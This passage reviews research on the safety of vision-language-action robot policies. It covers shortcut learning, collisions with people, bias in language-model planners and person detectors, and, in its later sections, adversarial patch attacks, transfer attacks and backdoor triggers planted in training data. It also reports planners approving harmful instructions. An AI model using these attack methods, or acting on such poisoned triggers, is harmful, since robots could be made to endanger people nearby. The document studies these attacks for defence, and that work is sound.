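| ABot-M0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 80.0 | Ma and colleagues |
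| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | *ΔWAM* |
| ΔWAM | 60.9 | 96.2 | 91.2 | 58.4 | 87.8 | *ΔWAM* |

ΔWAM's overall score appears too high. Weighting its seven category scores by the number of tasks in each gives about 82.8%, which would put it behind $\pi_{0.5}$. The same calculation for $\pi_{0.5}$ matches its reported total.

Models have improved most at handling changes to the arm's starting pose, where the best score in the table is 96.2%. None of these models reaches 80% when the camera is moved. On another simulated benchmark, which uses two-armed robots, ΔWAM succeeded in 19.1% of tasks with a moved camera and 91.3% with a changed layout, so its weakness with layouts may be specific to LIBERO-Plus.

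Scores also depend on how a team trains the model. *ΔWAM* reports a second training run of $\pi_0$ that scored 61.0% with a moved camera, compared with 13.8% for the first. Small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### Do colour and viewpoint matter on their own?

LIBERO-Plus measures how much each kind of change lowers success on average. *RoboView-Bias* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measures how unevenly a robot performs across individual colours and viewpoints. The researchers varied one visual factor at a time across 2,127 versions of a simulated grasping task, with 141 object colours and 21 camera positions among the variations, and checked that the object was clearly visible in each version. They tested $\pi_0$ and two systems in which a vision-language model chooses what to grasp and other software moves the arm.

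Each of the three failed completely from some viewpoints but did better from some new viewpoints than from the original one. All three were generally better at grasping strongly coloured objects, such as red ones, than grey or white ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the underlying vision models. For $\pi_0$ it could also come from the robot demonstrations, which varied the object's position and shape but not its colour.

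Their bias coefficient is the standard deviation of the success rate across the values of a factor, divided by the average success rate. For $\pi_0$, it was 38% for colour and 85% for camera position. Dividing by the average makes a robot with a low success rate look more biased. A robot that always succeeds from half the viewpoints and never from the rest scores 100%, while one that always succeeds from only a tenth of them scores 300%. Part of the gap between 38% and 85% therefore arises because $\pi_0$ succeeded less often in the camera tests (30% on average) than in the colour tests (54%).

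The effect of colour also depended strongly on the viewpoint, while the effect of viewpoint depended less on colour. Testing every colour from only one camera position can therefore miss a combination of colour and viewpoint that causes failure.

Part of the bias in MOKA, one of the planner-based systems, came from inconsistent wording. Its planner described the same block as a "geometric object", a "block" or a "red block", and the description affected how well the next module could find it. Liu and colleagues added a step that rewrites vague instructions to name visible features, such as "the small red cube". This cut MOKA's bias by 54.5% but helped $\pi_0$ much less.

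### When does a shortcut become a hazard?

A shortcut is mostly harmless when the arm closes on empty space, but dangerous when something vulnerable is where the object was during training. Suppose a glass always stood to the right of the plate in the demonstrations, and someone now moves it and rests a hand in its place. A policy that has memorised the position reaches for the hand at its usual speed, without visible hesitation, and closes the gripper.

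The results from Fei and colleagues make this error plausible, but they counted failed tasks, not collisions.

Ma and colleagues describe errors that illustrate what such failures can look like, though they did not establish whether a shortcut caused them. In simulated tabletop tasks with a humanoid, ABot-M0 sometimes swept an object away or carried on until time ran out after a missed grasp. In one sequence the hand stayed 20 to 30 cm from its target, although the joints followed their commands to within about 0.01 to 0.06 radians, so better motor control would not have helped. At a shared table, a hand that far off target could be in another person's space.

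Faster hardware does not correct a shortcut. A newer image can correct a movement based on an out-of-date one, but a policy that infers the object's position from the look of the room can make the same mistake with every new frame. Generating several movements from different random numbers may not expose the error, because they can all lead to the same wrong place.

A policy that ignores instructions is also harder to correct. The experiment with blank instructions shows that a robot can carry out a familiar task without being asked, so telling an arm to "leave the knife" may have no effect if it has always picked up the knife in that scene. Fei and colleagues changed instructions only before a task began, so they did not test whether a spoken correction works during a movement. A robot with this fault should have a stop command that bypasses the policy.

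Ordinary acceptance tests can miss shortcuts that a model has learned from false patterns in its training data. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of the original LIBERO tasks, where its shortcuts still worked. To find a shortcut, testers have to break the pattern deliberately, for example by moving the object while keeping everything else the same.

### Does more data cure it?

More recordings of the same kind do not remove a shortcut, because they repeat the pattern. Xing and colleagues argue that adding datasets that overlap as little as the existing ones do can even make policies worse. They note that the developers of $\pi_{0.5}$ and Gemini Robotics largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and collected their own data, holding some factors fixed while varying others. $\pi_{0.5}$ scores higher than $\pi_0$ on LIBERO-Plus, which fits this explanation, but the two models differ in other ways too.

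Some factors don't need to vary in the training data. If a developer mounts the camera in the same position on every robot, its angle will stay the same unless the mount shifts. This doesn't work for kitchen layouts because the developer can't control them.

Varied training data helps if irrelevant factors, such as camera angle, vary independently of the task. In one LIBERO experiment, Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each of the ten tasks its own angle. This reduced MiniVLA's success rate on swapped task-angle pairings to zero, because each angle now identified the exact task. Filming every task from the same set of angles avoids this.

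Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 simulated demonstrations with varied conditions. Its overall success rate rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the starting pose was different. The training data included the same general kinds of change as the test, so the result doesn't show how the policy would handle a new kind.

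Synthetic data can add variety without new recordings. Besides generating new camera views, Xing and colleagues digitally swapped objects between scenes. This lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25 on a real arm that had learned to link each of two fruits to a different camera and background. They have not tried either method on a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment.

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, used a video model to give 200 real recordings new backgrounds, textures and lighting. The model preserves the outlines in the original video, so the recorded movements still fit the new images. Trained on real recordings alone, $\pi_0$ picked up a toy in 40% of trials in the familiar setting and 5% with a new background. Adding the synthetic recordings raised these rates to 70% and 85%. Diffusion Policy's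 success rate with a new background rose from 0% to 85%. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

Keeping the recorded movements also limits what the policy can learn from this method. Changing the tablecloth trains the policy to ignore tablecloths, but the arm still goes to the same places. To learn to reach an object that has moved, the policy needs examples with different movements, which a developer must record or simulate.

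Too much synthetic data may also do harm. Tong and colleagues compared predicted movements with recorded ones in a cloth-folding task and combined the errors in familiar and new scenes into a robustness score. Real data alone scored 0 by definition. The score was 56 with one part synthetic data to one part real, 60 with two parts, 37 with three, 54 with four and 42 with five. The team treats the drop at three parts as a threshold, but the score rose again at four, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the drop. In familiar scenes, every mixture gave a higher prediction error than real data alone. Synthetic images can also contain artefacts, from which the policy could learn a new shortcut.

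## What happens when people are missing from the data or badly represented in it?

Most large robot datasets show a robot working alone. A policy trained on them has no examples of an arm pausing or backing away when a person reaches across the table. Adding people to the recordings helps, but the result depends on which people appear and what the robot does around them.

### What a robot learns from recordings with people

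In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded 10,563 demonstrations (164 hours) of a two-armed robot sharing a table with a person. In a third of the 60 tasks, the two work together, for example by handing over a duster. In another third, they do separate jobs side by side, and in the rest, the person directs the robot, for example by pointing.

The team then trained $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.6 on four tasks. For each task, one copy of each model learned from about 200 recordings with a person present, and another learned from about 200 recordings with no one there. Each copy then worked with a real person for 20 trials per task. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished every step without touching the person or anything the person held.

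Recordings with people helped most in the two tasks where the robot and a person worked side by side. In one, the robot sorted cans while the person sorted bottles, and their paths conflicted about twice per trial. In the other, both packed boxes, and their paths conflicted about three times per trial. Policies trained on recordings without people failed mainly by colliding with the person, and training on recordings with people sharply reduced these collisions for both models. When the robot only had to fetch a donut, recordings with and without people worked about equally well, because the instruction already specified which donut to take.

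For the policies trained with people, Song and colleagues also counted how often the robot retreated when the person's arm entered its workspace:

| Task | $\pi_{0.5}$ | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting waste | 100% of 43 conflicts | 89% of 47 |
| Packing boxes | 100% of 49 conflicts | 95% of 63 |

$\pi_{0.5}$ had no collisions in 92 conflicts, but its true collision rate could still be as high as about 3% per conflict. With three conflicts per task, that would be a collision in roughly one task in eleven. The count also excludes conflicts that occurred after the robot had already failed in another way. The robots carried out only four actions from each chunk before running the model again, and carrying out more could give worse results.

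### Why pausing was not enough

Including a person in the recordings did not by itself make the robot safe. In an early version of the waste-sorting task, the robot's remote operators stopped the arms when a person came close. The policy trained on those recordings frequently hit the person. The team then told the operators to pull the arms back instead, and the new policy learned to avoid people.

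The early policy may have failed because a stopped arm stays in the way, so someone who keeps moving can still run into it. Recordings of a stopped arm also contain no examples of moving out of someone's path. The team observed this failure during development and gives no collision rate for it. In the main comparison, the recordings with people differ from the others in showing both a person and the robot giving way. Song and colleagues attribute the improvement to the whole recording procedure, and the early failure suggests that the demonstrated retreat was essential.

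The timing of the pointing gesture mattered in a similar way. A policy trained on recordings in which the person pointed immediately after the instruction started moving before anyone had pointed. The team then varied the delay before pointing in the recordings, up to 30 seconds, and the new policy waited for as long as four minutes.

A policy can also come to depend on a person being present. The policy trained to put bread in a container using only recordings that included people waited for a pointing gesture even when nobody was there to give it. Training on recordings with and without people solved this and gave the highest success rates in both situations.

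It is less clear whether careful behaviour survives further training. Song and colleagues first trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on 41 other tasks with people and then taught it to sort waste. The model needed only 50 new demonstrations to match a policy that had skipped the first stage and learned from 200. But the new demonstrations also included a person. A factory would find it easier to record a new task with the robot alone, and the team leaves open whether the robot would still give way to people after such training.

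The dataset comes from one site, where ten people played the human role, with only one at the table at a time. When two people sorted waste beside the robot, $\pi_{0.5}$ avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at once, which never occurs in the training data.

### Is the most successful policy the safest?

*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated benchmark of 37 tasks in which an animated person is active near the robot arm. The person may signal what they need, do part of the job, pick up an object the robot was about to use, or work on something unrelated. The team trained four policies on 11,100 scripted demonstrations of these tasks and tested each policy 100 times per task. Any collision with the person counted as a failure.

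They also wrote two conventional controllers that receive exact object positions from the simulator. One is also given the person's pose and information about how the person's actions change the task, while the other gets no information about what the person is doing.

| Controller | Task success | Episodes with a collision | Average closest distance to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with full information | 99% | 0% | 15.8 cm |
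| Expert without information about the person | 48% | 29.9% | 12.6 cm |
| $\pi_0$ | 19% | 20.7% | 9.5 cm |
| ACT | 10% | 10.2% | 13.3 cm |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% | 12.0 cm |
| SmolVLA, a small VLA | 6% | 21.4% | 10.4 cm |

The most successful learned policy, $\pi_0$, collided about twice as often as ACT and came closer to the person on average. SmolVLA had both the lowest success rate and the highest collision rate among the learned policies, although a policy that rarely succeeds can sometimes avoid collisions because it barely reaches into the shared space.

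ACT's advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table. Zhou and colleagues attribute 22–27% of the learned policies' failures to collisions. ACT failed in 90% of its episodes, so if collisions caused 22% of those failures, they would have occurred in about 20% of all episodes, not the 10.2% reported.

The gap between 99% and 19% reflects more than how badly $\pi_0$ handles people, because the expert also had perfect information about the objects. When the person worked on something unrelated, the expert given no information about the person still succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 31% for $\pi_0$. Most of the loss there must come from ordinary difficulty with handling objects. When the person interrupted the robot's own task, that expert almost always failed, and $\pi_0$ succeeded in 9% of attempts.

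Training with people had a modest benefit in this benchmark. Zhou and colleagues trained separate ACT policies on demonstrations with and without the simulated person. Including the person raised average success around people from 10% to 15% and hardly changed success when the robot was alone. They then tested policies trained in simulation on a real arm that had to empty a bin, with 30 trials per setting. When a person did part of the job, training with people raised success from 13% to 33%. When a person interrupted by handling or blocking an object, the robot failed every time, whether or not its training had included people.

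Interruptions were also the hardest case in a second simulated benchmark, *HRIBench*. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GR00T N1.5, $\pi_{0.5}$ and ACT on 50 examples per task, all with a simulated person. GR00T N1.5 and $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in about half the episodes in which the person gave cues or worked with the robot. When the person disrupted the task, each of the three policies succeeded in only 10% of episodes, and they often failed because they carried on with the original plan. Judging by the scores, each policy was tested on only about 30 such episodes.

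These policies had seen people in training and still failed, so the absence of people from the data cannot be the whole explanation. The better results in HABIT could come from its consistent demonstrations of retreat, its use of real people, or its training of a separate policy for each task, but none of these experiments isolates the cause.

### Do robots treat some people differently?

When people do appear in the data, a model can learn prejudices about them. In an early demonstration in 2022, Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested an existing robot control method built on CLIP, a model that matches images to text. According to a later summary in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024), the system identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races, and it chose women as "doctors"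 significantly less often than men. A robot told to bring something to the doctor could therefore pass over a female doctor and go to a man.

Azeem and colleagues themselves tested several language models as robot planners. They used the SayCan method, in which the model assigns a probability to each action the robot could take. If $i$ is the text describing the situation and $l$ is one of the available options, the robot chooses

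$$l^* = \arg\max_{l}\; p(l \mid i).$$

For example, the text might describe the robot as interacting with a German person and offer "close", "moderate" and "far" as options for how far away it should stand. The team changed only the description of the person, using terms for gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. Other tasks asked the model how much to trust a co-worker, whom to rescue first, who posed a security risk, or which of two people should carry a heavy box. When the text named two people, the team averaged the results over both orders, because a model may favour whoever comes first.

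The models produced discriminatory results, labelling people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not those described as "European" or "able-bodied". The researchers included some derogatory terms to see how models would respond to them, so part of this effect may come from the wording. Users could still say those words to a robot that accepts unrestricted speech.

A small bias can matter more when the robot always chooses the most probable action. Suppose a model gives a "moderate" distance a probability of 41% and a "close" distance 40% for one person, and the reverse for another. The probabilities differ by one percentage point, but the robot always stands closer to the second person.

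A robot that keeps further away from people of one nationality treats them worse but is less likely to hit them. A low trust score is more dangerous. Azeem and colleagues based their trust task on earlier work in which a robot uses trust to decide how much weight to give a person's commands. If such a robot gave low trust scores to people who cannot speak, it might give less weight to a disabled co-worker's signal to stop.

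All the models failed a separate safety test by approving harmful instructions, including one to take away a person's mobility aid.

These experiments tested only the text output of models from 2024 or earlier, without moving a robot. They don't show how the planners of late 2026 would respond. They also assume that the model receives a description of the person from a developer, a camera system or a conversation. A VLA that works directly from images doesn't need that description. If it treats people unequally, the cause is more likely to be how often different people appear in its training data and what the robot does near them in those examples.

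### How a missed person leaves less room to stop

Many robots use a separate person detector, a program that finds people in camera images. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which such detectors were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. The audits tested detectors, not VLAs, but a robot that relies on a detector to trigger a stop can fail to stop for a person the detector misses.

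A late detection uses up part of the protective distance, which came to 1.1 m in the earlier example of a person walking towards a moving arm. If the detector misses the person in $n$ further frames, each lasting $\Delta t$, the gap shrinks by

$$\Delta S = (v_h + v_r)\,n\,\Delta t$$

before the robot begins to respond, with $v_h$ and $v_r$ again the speeds of the person and the robot. At the example's combined speed of 2.1 m/s and 30 frames a second, each missed frame costs 7 cm.

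The next table shows how many frames the detector needs for a 99.9% chance of detecting someone at least once, depending on how reliably it detects that person in a single frame. It assumes that each frame is an independent chance.

| Chance of detection in one frame | Frames needed | Distance lost after the first frame |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 7 cm |
| 95% | 3 | 14 cm |
| 80% | 5 | 28 cm |
| 50% | 10 | 63 cm |

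These detection rates are illustrative, not taken from the audits. A robot needs 21 cm more room for someone it detects 80% of the time than for someone it detects 99% of the time, so a single distance based on the detector's average performance would protect the first person less well. At a detection rate of 50%, the 63 cm lost exceeds the 37 cm that the original calculation allowed for braking, so in the worst case the person reaches the arm before it starts to slow down.

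The real difference could be larger, because misses are rarely independent. If a detector fails to recognise a crouching child in one frame, it will probably fail in the next, which looks almost the same. The robot may then never trigger a stop.

Errors in locating a person have a similar effect because they require a larger margin $Z_d$ in the protective distance. If a detector is typically 5 cm off for adults but 15 cm off for children, a margin chosen for adults is 10 cm too small for children. A laser scanner that responds to any object avoids part of the problem because it doesn't have to recognise a person.

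General vision-language models are not yet a reliable substitute for a detector. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) tested three such models on short simulated clips of a robot sharing a home with a person. On average, the models correctly identified 39% of the clips in which the robot was touching the person. They did better at warning of a collision less than 0.7 seconds away, with 57% correct, but also raised many false alarms.

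A VLA has no separate detector and no explicit protective distance, so if it overlooks someone in its way, it plans a path through them. Researchers have to run the VLA near different people and count collisions to find out whether this happens more often to some people than to others.

### Does the risk of collision differ between people?

Song and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with three people of different builds: 162 cm and 57 kg, 180 cm and 77 kg, and 170 cm and 120 kg. For each task, one person was in the training data and the other two were new to the policy. Across six tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 75.8% of trials with the familiar person and 64.2% with the new ones. Unfamiliar clothing colours caused a similar drop, to 65.0%.

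Most of the additional failures were ordinary handling errors, such as a slipped grasp. The robots gave way to unfamiliar people about as well as to familiar ones, but followed their pointing gestures less reliably. The result on giving way is encouraging, but each new person took part in only ten trials per task, and even zero collisions in ten trials would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26%.

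The team also retrained $\pi_{0.5}$ on recordings with blurred faces, and its success on each task changed by at most one trial in 20. The policy therefore doesn't seem to need faces to work with people. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of skin colour, because hands and arms remained visible. Everyone in the dataset was a full-time employee, so the recordings are unlikely to show how a robot should behave around a child.

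Simulation makes it easier to repeat the same encounter with different people. Wang and colleagues, for example, generated 2,940 episodes split equally among three human figures. But three figures cover little of the variety in a real household. A difference in collision risk can also be hard to detect. If a robot hit one group in 3% of conflicts and another in 6%, researchers would need about 750 conflicts with each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference, whereas the total for $\pi_{0.5}$ in HABIT was 92.

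## How can someone make a robot move wrongly by changing what it sees?

An adversarial perturbation is a change someone deliberately makes to a robot's input to make the robot act wrongly, whereas hallucination and most data bias are unintentional. The change can be a faint alteration of every pixel in the camera image, or a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, in the camera's view.

Glare, sensor noise or a moved lamp can alter the image enough to make a policy fail, but an attacker searches for the change that does the most damage. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much that search adds. In LIBERO simulations, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks with nothing added to the scene, 39.5% with an ordinary picture in the camera's view, and 100% with a picture optimised against the model. An unfamiliar picture therefore adds about 16 percentage points to the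 failure rate, and optimising it adds about 60 more.

### What the attacker searches for

In the simplest attack, the attacker wants the action to be as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal P}\; \mathbb{E}_{o,l}\Big[d\big(\pi_\theta(o\oplus\delta,\,l),\;\pi_\theta(o,\,l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $o\oplus\delta$ is the camera image with the perturbation $\delta$ in it, $l$ is the instruction, and $d$ measures how far apart two actions are. The set $\mathcal P$ contains the changes the attacker can make, such as every pattern that fits on a card of a given size. The average runs over many images and instructions, so that one pattern works throughout a task.

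A targeted attack steers the robot towards a chosen action $a^\star$, such as moving forward:

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal P}\; \mathbb{E}_{o,l}\Big[d\big(\pi_\theta(o\oplus\delta,\,l),\;a^\star\big)\Big].$$

Neither formula mentions harm. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, put harm into the definition by looking for the smallest perturbation that leads to an unsafe state:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad\text{such that}\quad \Phi\big(\pi_\theta(o+\delta,\,l)\big)\notin \mathcal S_{\text{safe}},$$

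where $\Phi$ gives the state of the robot, the objects and the people after the action.

What an attacker can achieve depends on their access to the model:

- With white-box access, the attacker can see inside the model and calculate how each pixel affects the action.
- With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and observe the resulting actions, and has to estimate the effect of each change by trial.
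- In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the patch on a different model and never touches the one in the robot.

Attacks that transfer between models matter because many robots run fine-tuned copies of public models. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes an attacker who optimises a patch on the public model and uses it against copies that others have fine-tuned for tasks the attacker doesn't know.

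An attacker who uses a printed patch needs to get into the room with the robot, whereas one who alters the images directly has to break into the camera, the robot's memory or its network connection.

### Why a robot is not an image classifier

An image classifier assigns one label to one picture, and an attack on it succeeds or fails at once, whereas a robot's actions change the next picture it sees. Huang and colleagues point out that single frames in a robot's task have no correct label for an attacker to change, and that a direction chosen at the start can become useless once the robot or the person has moved.

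The feedback also lets small errors grow. Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics*, adapt a standard argument about imitation learning. Suppose a policy errs with probability $p$ at each step in familiar situations, and that after the first error it is in unfamiliar territory and every later step is wrong too. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is then about

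$$\tfrac12\,p\,T^2.$$

With $p=0.1\%$ and $T=100$, that is about 5 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 if errors did not lead to more errors. The paper calls this quantity a probability, but it can exceed 1, so it makes more sense as a count. It is a worst case, because feedback also lets a policy correct itself. An attacker who raises $p$ or causes the first error early needs no further effort to cause the rest of the damage.

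A camera mounted on the robot arm's wrist can make an attack harder, because a patch has to work from changing distances and angles and while objects partly cover it. Attacks are easier when the model outputs a chunk of several actions at once, because one misleading image can determine the whole chunk.

The first studies of such weaknesses in robots with language models date from 2024. Wu and colleagues reworded instructions and slightly changed the scene for two such systems, and success fell by 22.2% and 14.6%. They distinguish these ordinary variations from attacks. Huang and colleagues cite two studies of attacks. In 2024, Chen and co-authors attacked diffusion policies to push an arm off its path, and Taowen Wang and co-authors later used patches to mislead OpenVLA. Wang's team assumed that the attacker could see inside the model and observe the entire run beforehand. The 2026 experiments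 relax those assumptions.

### Patches that look ordinary

Early patches looked like coloured static, which a person in the room might notice. Han and colleagues instead start from an ordinary picture and have an image generator redraw it in steps. At each step they adjust the picture slightly to bring it closer to triggering the attacker's chosen action, while the generator keeps it looking natural.

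Their black-box attack, which used only the actions that the policy returned, made OpenVLA fail 86% of simulated tasks. $\pi_0$-FAST, a relative of $\pi_0$ that generates its actions as tokens, failed all of them with the optimised picture and 20.8% with a picture that was not optimised. By default the attack needs about 200,000 queries per patch. A company that offers its policy over the internet could notice and block that many queries, but an attacker who owns the same model can run them in private.

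Failure here means only that the robot did not complete the task. To check whether the attack controlled the robot or merely confused it, the team counted how many steps matched the action the attacker had chosen. For OpenVLA, the share was 82% with white-box access, 67% with black-box access and 25% with no patch.

The paper also lists "physical" results, in which the black-box patches caused 79.3% of tasks to fail. The team built those patches on a model trained with real recordings, but the tests also appear to have taken place in simulation. In a separate demonstration, a printed patch made a real Franka arm stop while it was moving a slice of bread to a basket. The arm resumed when someone removed the patch and stopped again when it was put back. In other runs, the arm moved forward when it should not have. The paper does not report the number of trials or measure contact with people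 or objects.

### A patch built from the start of a task

An attacker can rarely record a whole task in advance. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who sees only the first 10 to 40 frames. The attacker can query the model and use some internal information, including its attention weights, but cannot change the model or send commands to the robot. This level of access is between white-box and black-box.

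The attacker designs the patch to shift the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to push the gripper in the direction that would bend its path most sharply. The attacker works out both effects from the opening frames and leaves the same patch in place for the rest of the task.

OpenVLA failed an average of 81% of simulated tasks with 30 frames and 59% with 10 frames. Earlier patch methods caused failure rates of at most about 59% with the same 30 frames. The commanded direction typically changed by 30 to 60 degrees in the first frame after the patch appeared. The attack was weaker on short tasks with little freedom of movement, where the policy often corrected small deviations in time.

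This team also ran the largest of the real-robot tests. A printed patch in view of an overhead camera cut an arm's success rate from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls, with 50 trials per condition. These too were failures to complete a task. Wang and colleagues describe overshoots, oscillations and detours, any of which could make the arm hit a person at the same table, but they did not measure how close the arm came to anyone.

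Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics card, while even the longest simulated task lasts only 26 seconds at 20 actions per second. An attacker would therefore have to watch one run and sabotage a later, similar one. Many factory tasks repeat closely enough to make this possible.

### One patch against five policies

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well a single patch optimised against one robot policy works against others. They used white-box access to FastWAM, a world action model, to optimise the patch to disturb the internal signals from which the model computes its actions. They then used the same patch against four other policies, knowing only their public names. The table shows task success in simulation, with 400 episodes per figure. The random patch has the same size and position but no optimised pattern.

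| Policy | Attacker's access | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | white-box | 95.5% | 62.3% | 35.3% |
| LaWAM | none | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | none | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | none | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% |
| $\pi_0$ | none | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% |

The patch did more damage to $\pi_0$ than to the model used to make the patch, so keeping a model's weights secret offers limited protection. The effect varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With the patch, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 8% of tasks in one LIBERO suite and 82% in another. All five policies do very well on LIBERO without a patch and have probably learned from similar scenes, so it is unclear how well a patch would transfer to robots with different training data.

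The patch's position mattered as much as its pattern. With the same patch elsewhere on the simulated table, success rates were between 50% and 91%. The team could also move the patch to disrupt a chosen part of a task. When they aimed it at the second object in two-object tasks, the robots completed only 10 of 300 attempts. In 87% of the failures, the robot still handled the first object correctly, so someone checking only the start of the task would have missed the problem.

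Liu and colleagues report that printed patches also caused a real robot to fail to complete tasks, though their main text gives no figures.

It is not settled why one patch works against different models. The paper on visual-proprioceptive consistency found that a patch can produce features resembling a robot arm at the patch's location in the model's encoding of the image. If so, the policy may get the position of the robot's real arm wrong, and this error could carry over between tasks because the arm appears in all of them. This suggests defending the robot by checking the image against its joint sensors, which a printed pattern cannot alter.

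### What remains after the patch is gone

Removing an adversarial patch from a robot's view restores the image but doesn't move the arm back. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this in simulation in *Beyond Patch Removal*. They attacked OpenVLA-OFT by digitally pasting a patch into both camera views, having made the patch in advance to disrupt how the model encodes images. With the patch always present, the success rate on long tasks fell from 91% to 9%, while a random pattern of the same size lowered it only to 80%.

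The team then removed the patch at different moments and let the policy continue with a clean view for the time it would normally have left. For comparison, they started other runs from states reached under a random patch, or after adding errors as large as those the attack caused, always in one random direction. The table gives the share of long tasks that the robot still completed. Time is measured from when the patch began to noticeably affect the robot's actions.

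| Patch removed after | Optimised patch | Equal-sized errors in one direction | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 77.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% |
| 0.4 s (one chunk) | 70.7% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 s (two chunks) | 64.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 2 s (five chunks) | 36.2% | 87.0% | 95.7% |

After two seconds, the attack had caused a drop about 51 percentage points larger than equal-sized errors in one direction did (95% confidence interval 38 to 62). Neither the size of the errors nor their steady direction can explain that gap, and Wu and colleagues did not find the mechanism. The result was similar in a second group of tasks, with 39.3% recovery after two seconds.

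The lasting damage was mostly lost time. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended at its step limit, so a robot with more time might have recovered more often. But on the long tasks, the attacked arm spent an average of 8.9 steps in contact with the scene, compared with 0.5 for the unattacked arm. The simulation contained no people, but unplanned contact could injure someone sharing a table with the robot.

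### Do these attacks endanger people?

Huang and colleagues argue that an attack that only makes a robot fail or stall may not be a safety problem. Their benchmark therefore counts violations of safety limits rather than failed tasks. It draws on ISO/TS 15066, which specifies the protective distance, and covers nine simulated tabletop scenarios in which a robot uses a sharp tool, moves something near a person or works among fragile objects.

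The attack alters the camera images themselves, using white-box access to the policy. A separate network predicts from the current scene which change of movement would break the limit, for example a shift towards the person. A standard method then computes the pixel changes that produce this movement, frame by frame. The targets were ACT and Baku, two policies far smaller than current VLAs. The table shows how often the attack broke each type of limit, averaged over three scenarios with 20 runs each.

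| Limit | ACT | Baku |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between a dangerous tool and a person | 60% | 83% |
| Speed or grip while handling objects near a person | 43% | 60% |
| Collision with objects the robot should not touch | 47% | 53% |

These averages come from the paper's results for each scenario and differ from those in its introduction. Rates for individual scenarios ranged from 10% to 100%. The results don't include how often the policies broke the same limits without the attack, so the attack's effect could be smaller than these averages.

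Under attack, ACT's path stayed close to its normal one, so a check for jerky or unusual motion could easily miss the attack. The attack also depended heavily on access to the target model. Its success rate against ACT fell from 50% to 10% when the perturbation was built on a substitute model.

The team altered recorded images of an arm cutting an apple, computed the resulting actions and replayed them on a real arm. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned the knife towards a nearby person and approached them. Because the arm was replaying computed actions and not responding to a live camera, the test doesn't show that an attacker could sustain a dangerous movement while the person moves and the policy receives new images.

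None of these tests measured whether a printed patch can make a robot endanger people. Printed patches work on real arms, but those tests counted failed tasks. The tests that measured danger to people relied on altering the images inside the system.

### When the attacker supplies the training data

Someone can also deliberately bias the training data by planting a false pattern in the recordings a policy learns from. For example, a few altered demonstrations might pair a certain mug with a sudden swing of the arm, so that the policy learns to make that movement whenever it sees the mug. This learned response is called a backdoor, and the mug is its trigger. The policy behaves normally when the mug is absent, so an acceptance test without the mug will not reveal the backdoor.

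Li and colleagues consider backdoors a particular risk for VLAs because developers fine-tune these models on demonstrations that come from many sources and may be unchecked. Their survey also covers triggers other than objects, such as a particular position of the robot's joints, and attacks that exploit action chunks. Retraining may not remove a backdoor. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) cites a study of backdoors designed to survive a buyer's fine-tuning.

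A person can also get a robot to do harm by wording an instruction so that it slips past the model's restrictions.

### Would an attacker bother?

Adversarial patches are arguably more elaborate than an attacker needs. Someone who can put a patch on a table could also cover the camera, loosen a cable or push a glass into the arm's path. An attacker who can reach the robot's network may not need to change what it sees. Wang and colleagues mention attacks that inject false data or flood a robot's connection, as well as known weaknesses in ROS, software that many robots run on.

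The objection is strong against attacks that alter the camera stream, because an attacker with that much control could often change the motor commands directly. Altering the images still has one advantage for the attacker. The policy itself generates the resulting commands, so they may look normal to anyone checking the log.

A printed patch can make a robot move wrongly without being noticed, because it can look like an ordinary picture among other things on a table. Covering the camera, by contrast, stops the robot or makes it fail in an obvious way. An attacker needs no password to use a patch, and securing the network does not prevent this kind of attack. A patch can also spoil one part of a task while leaving the rest alone, and the same print can work on robots from different developers.

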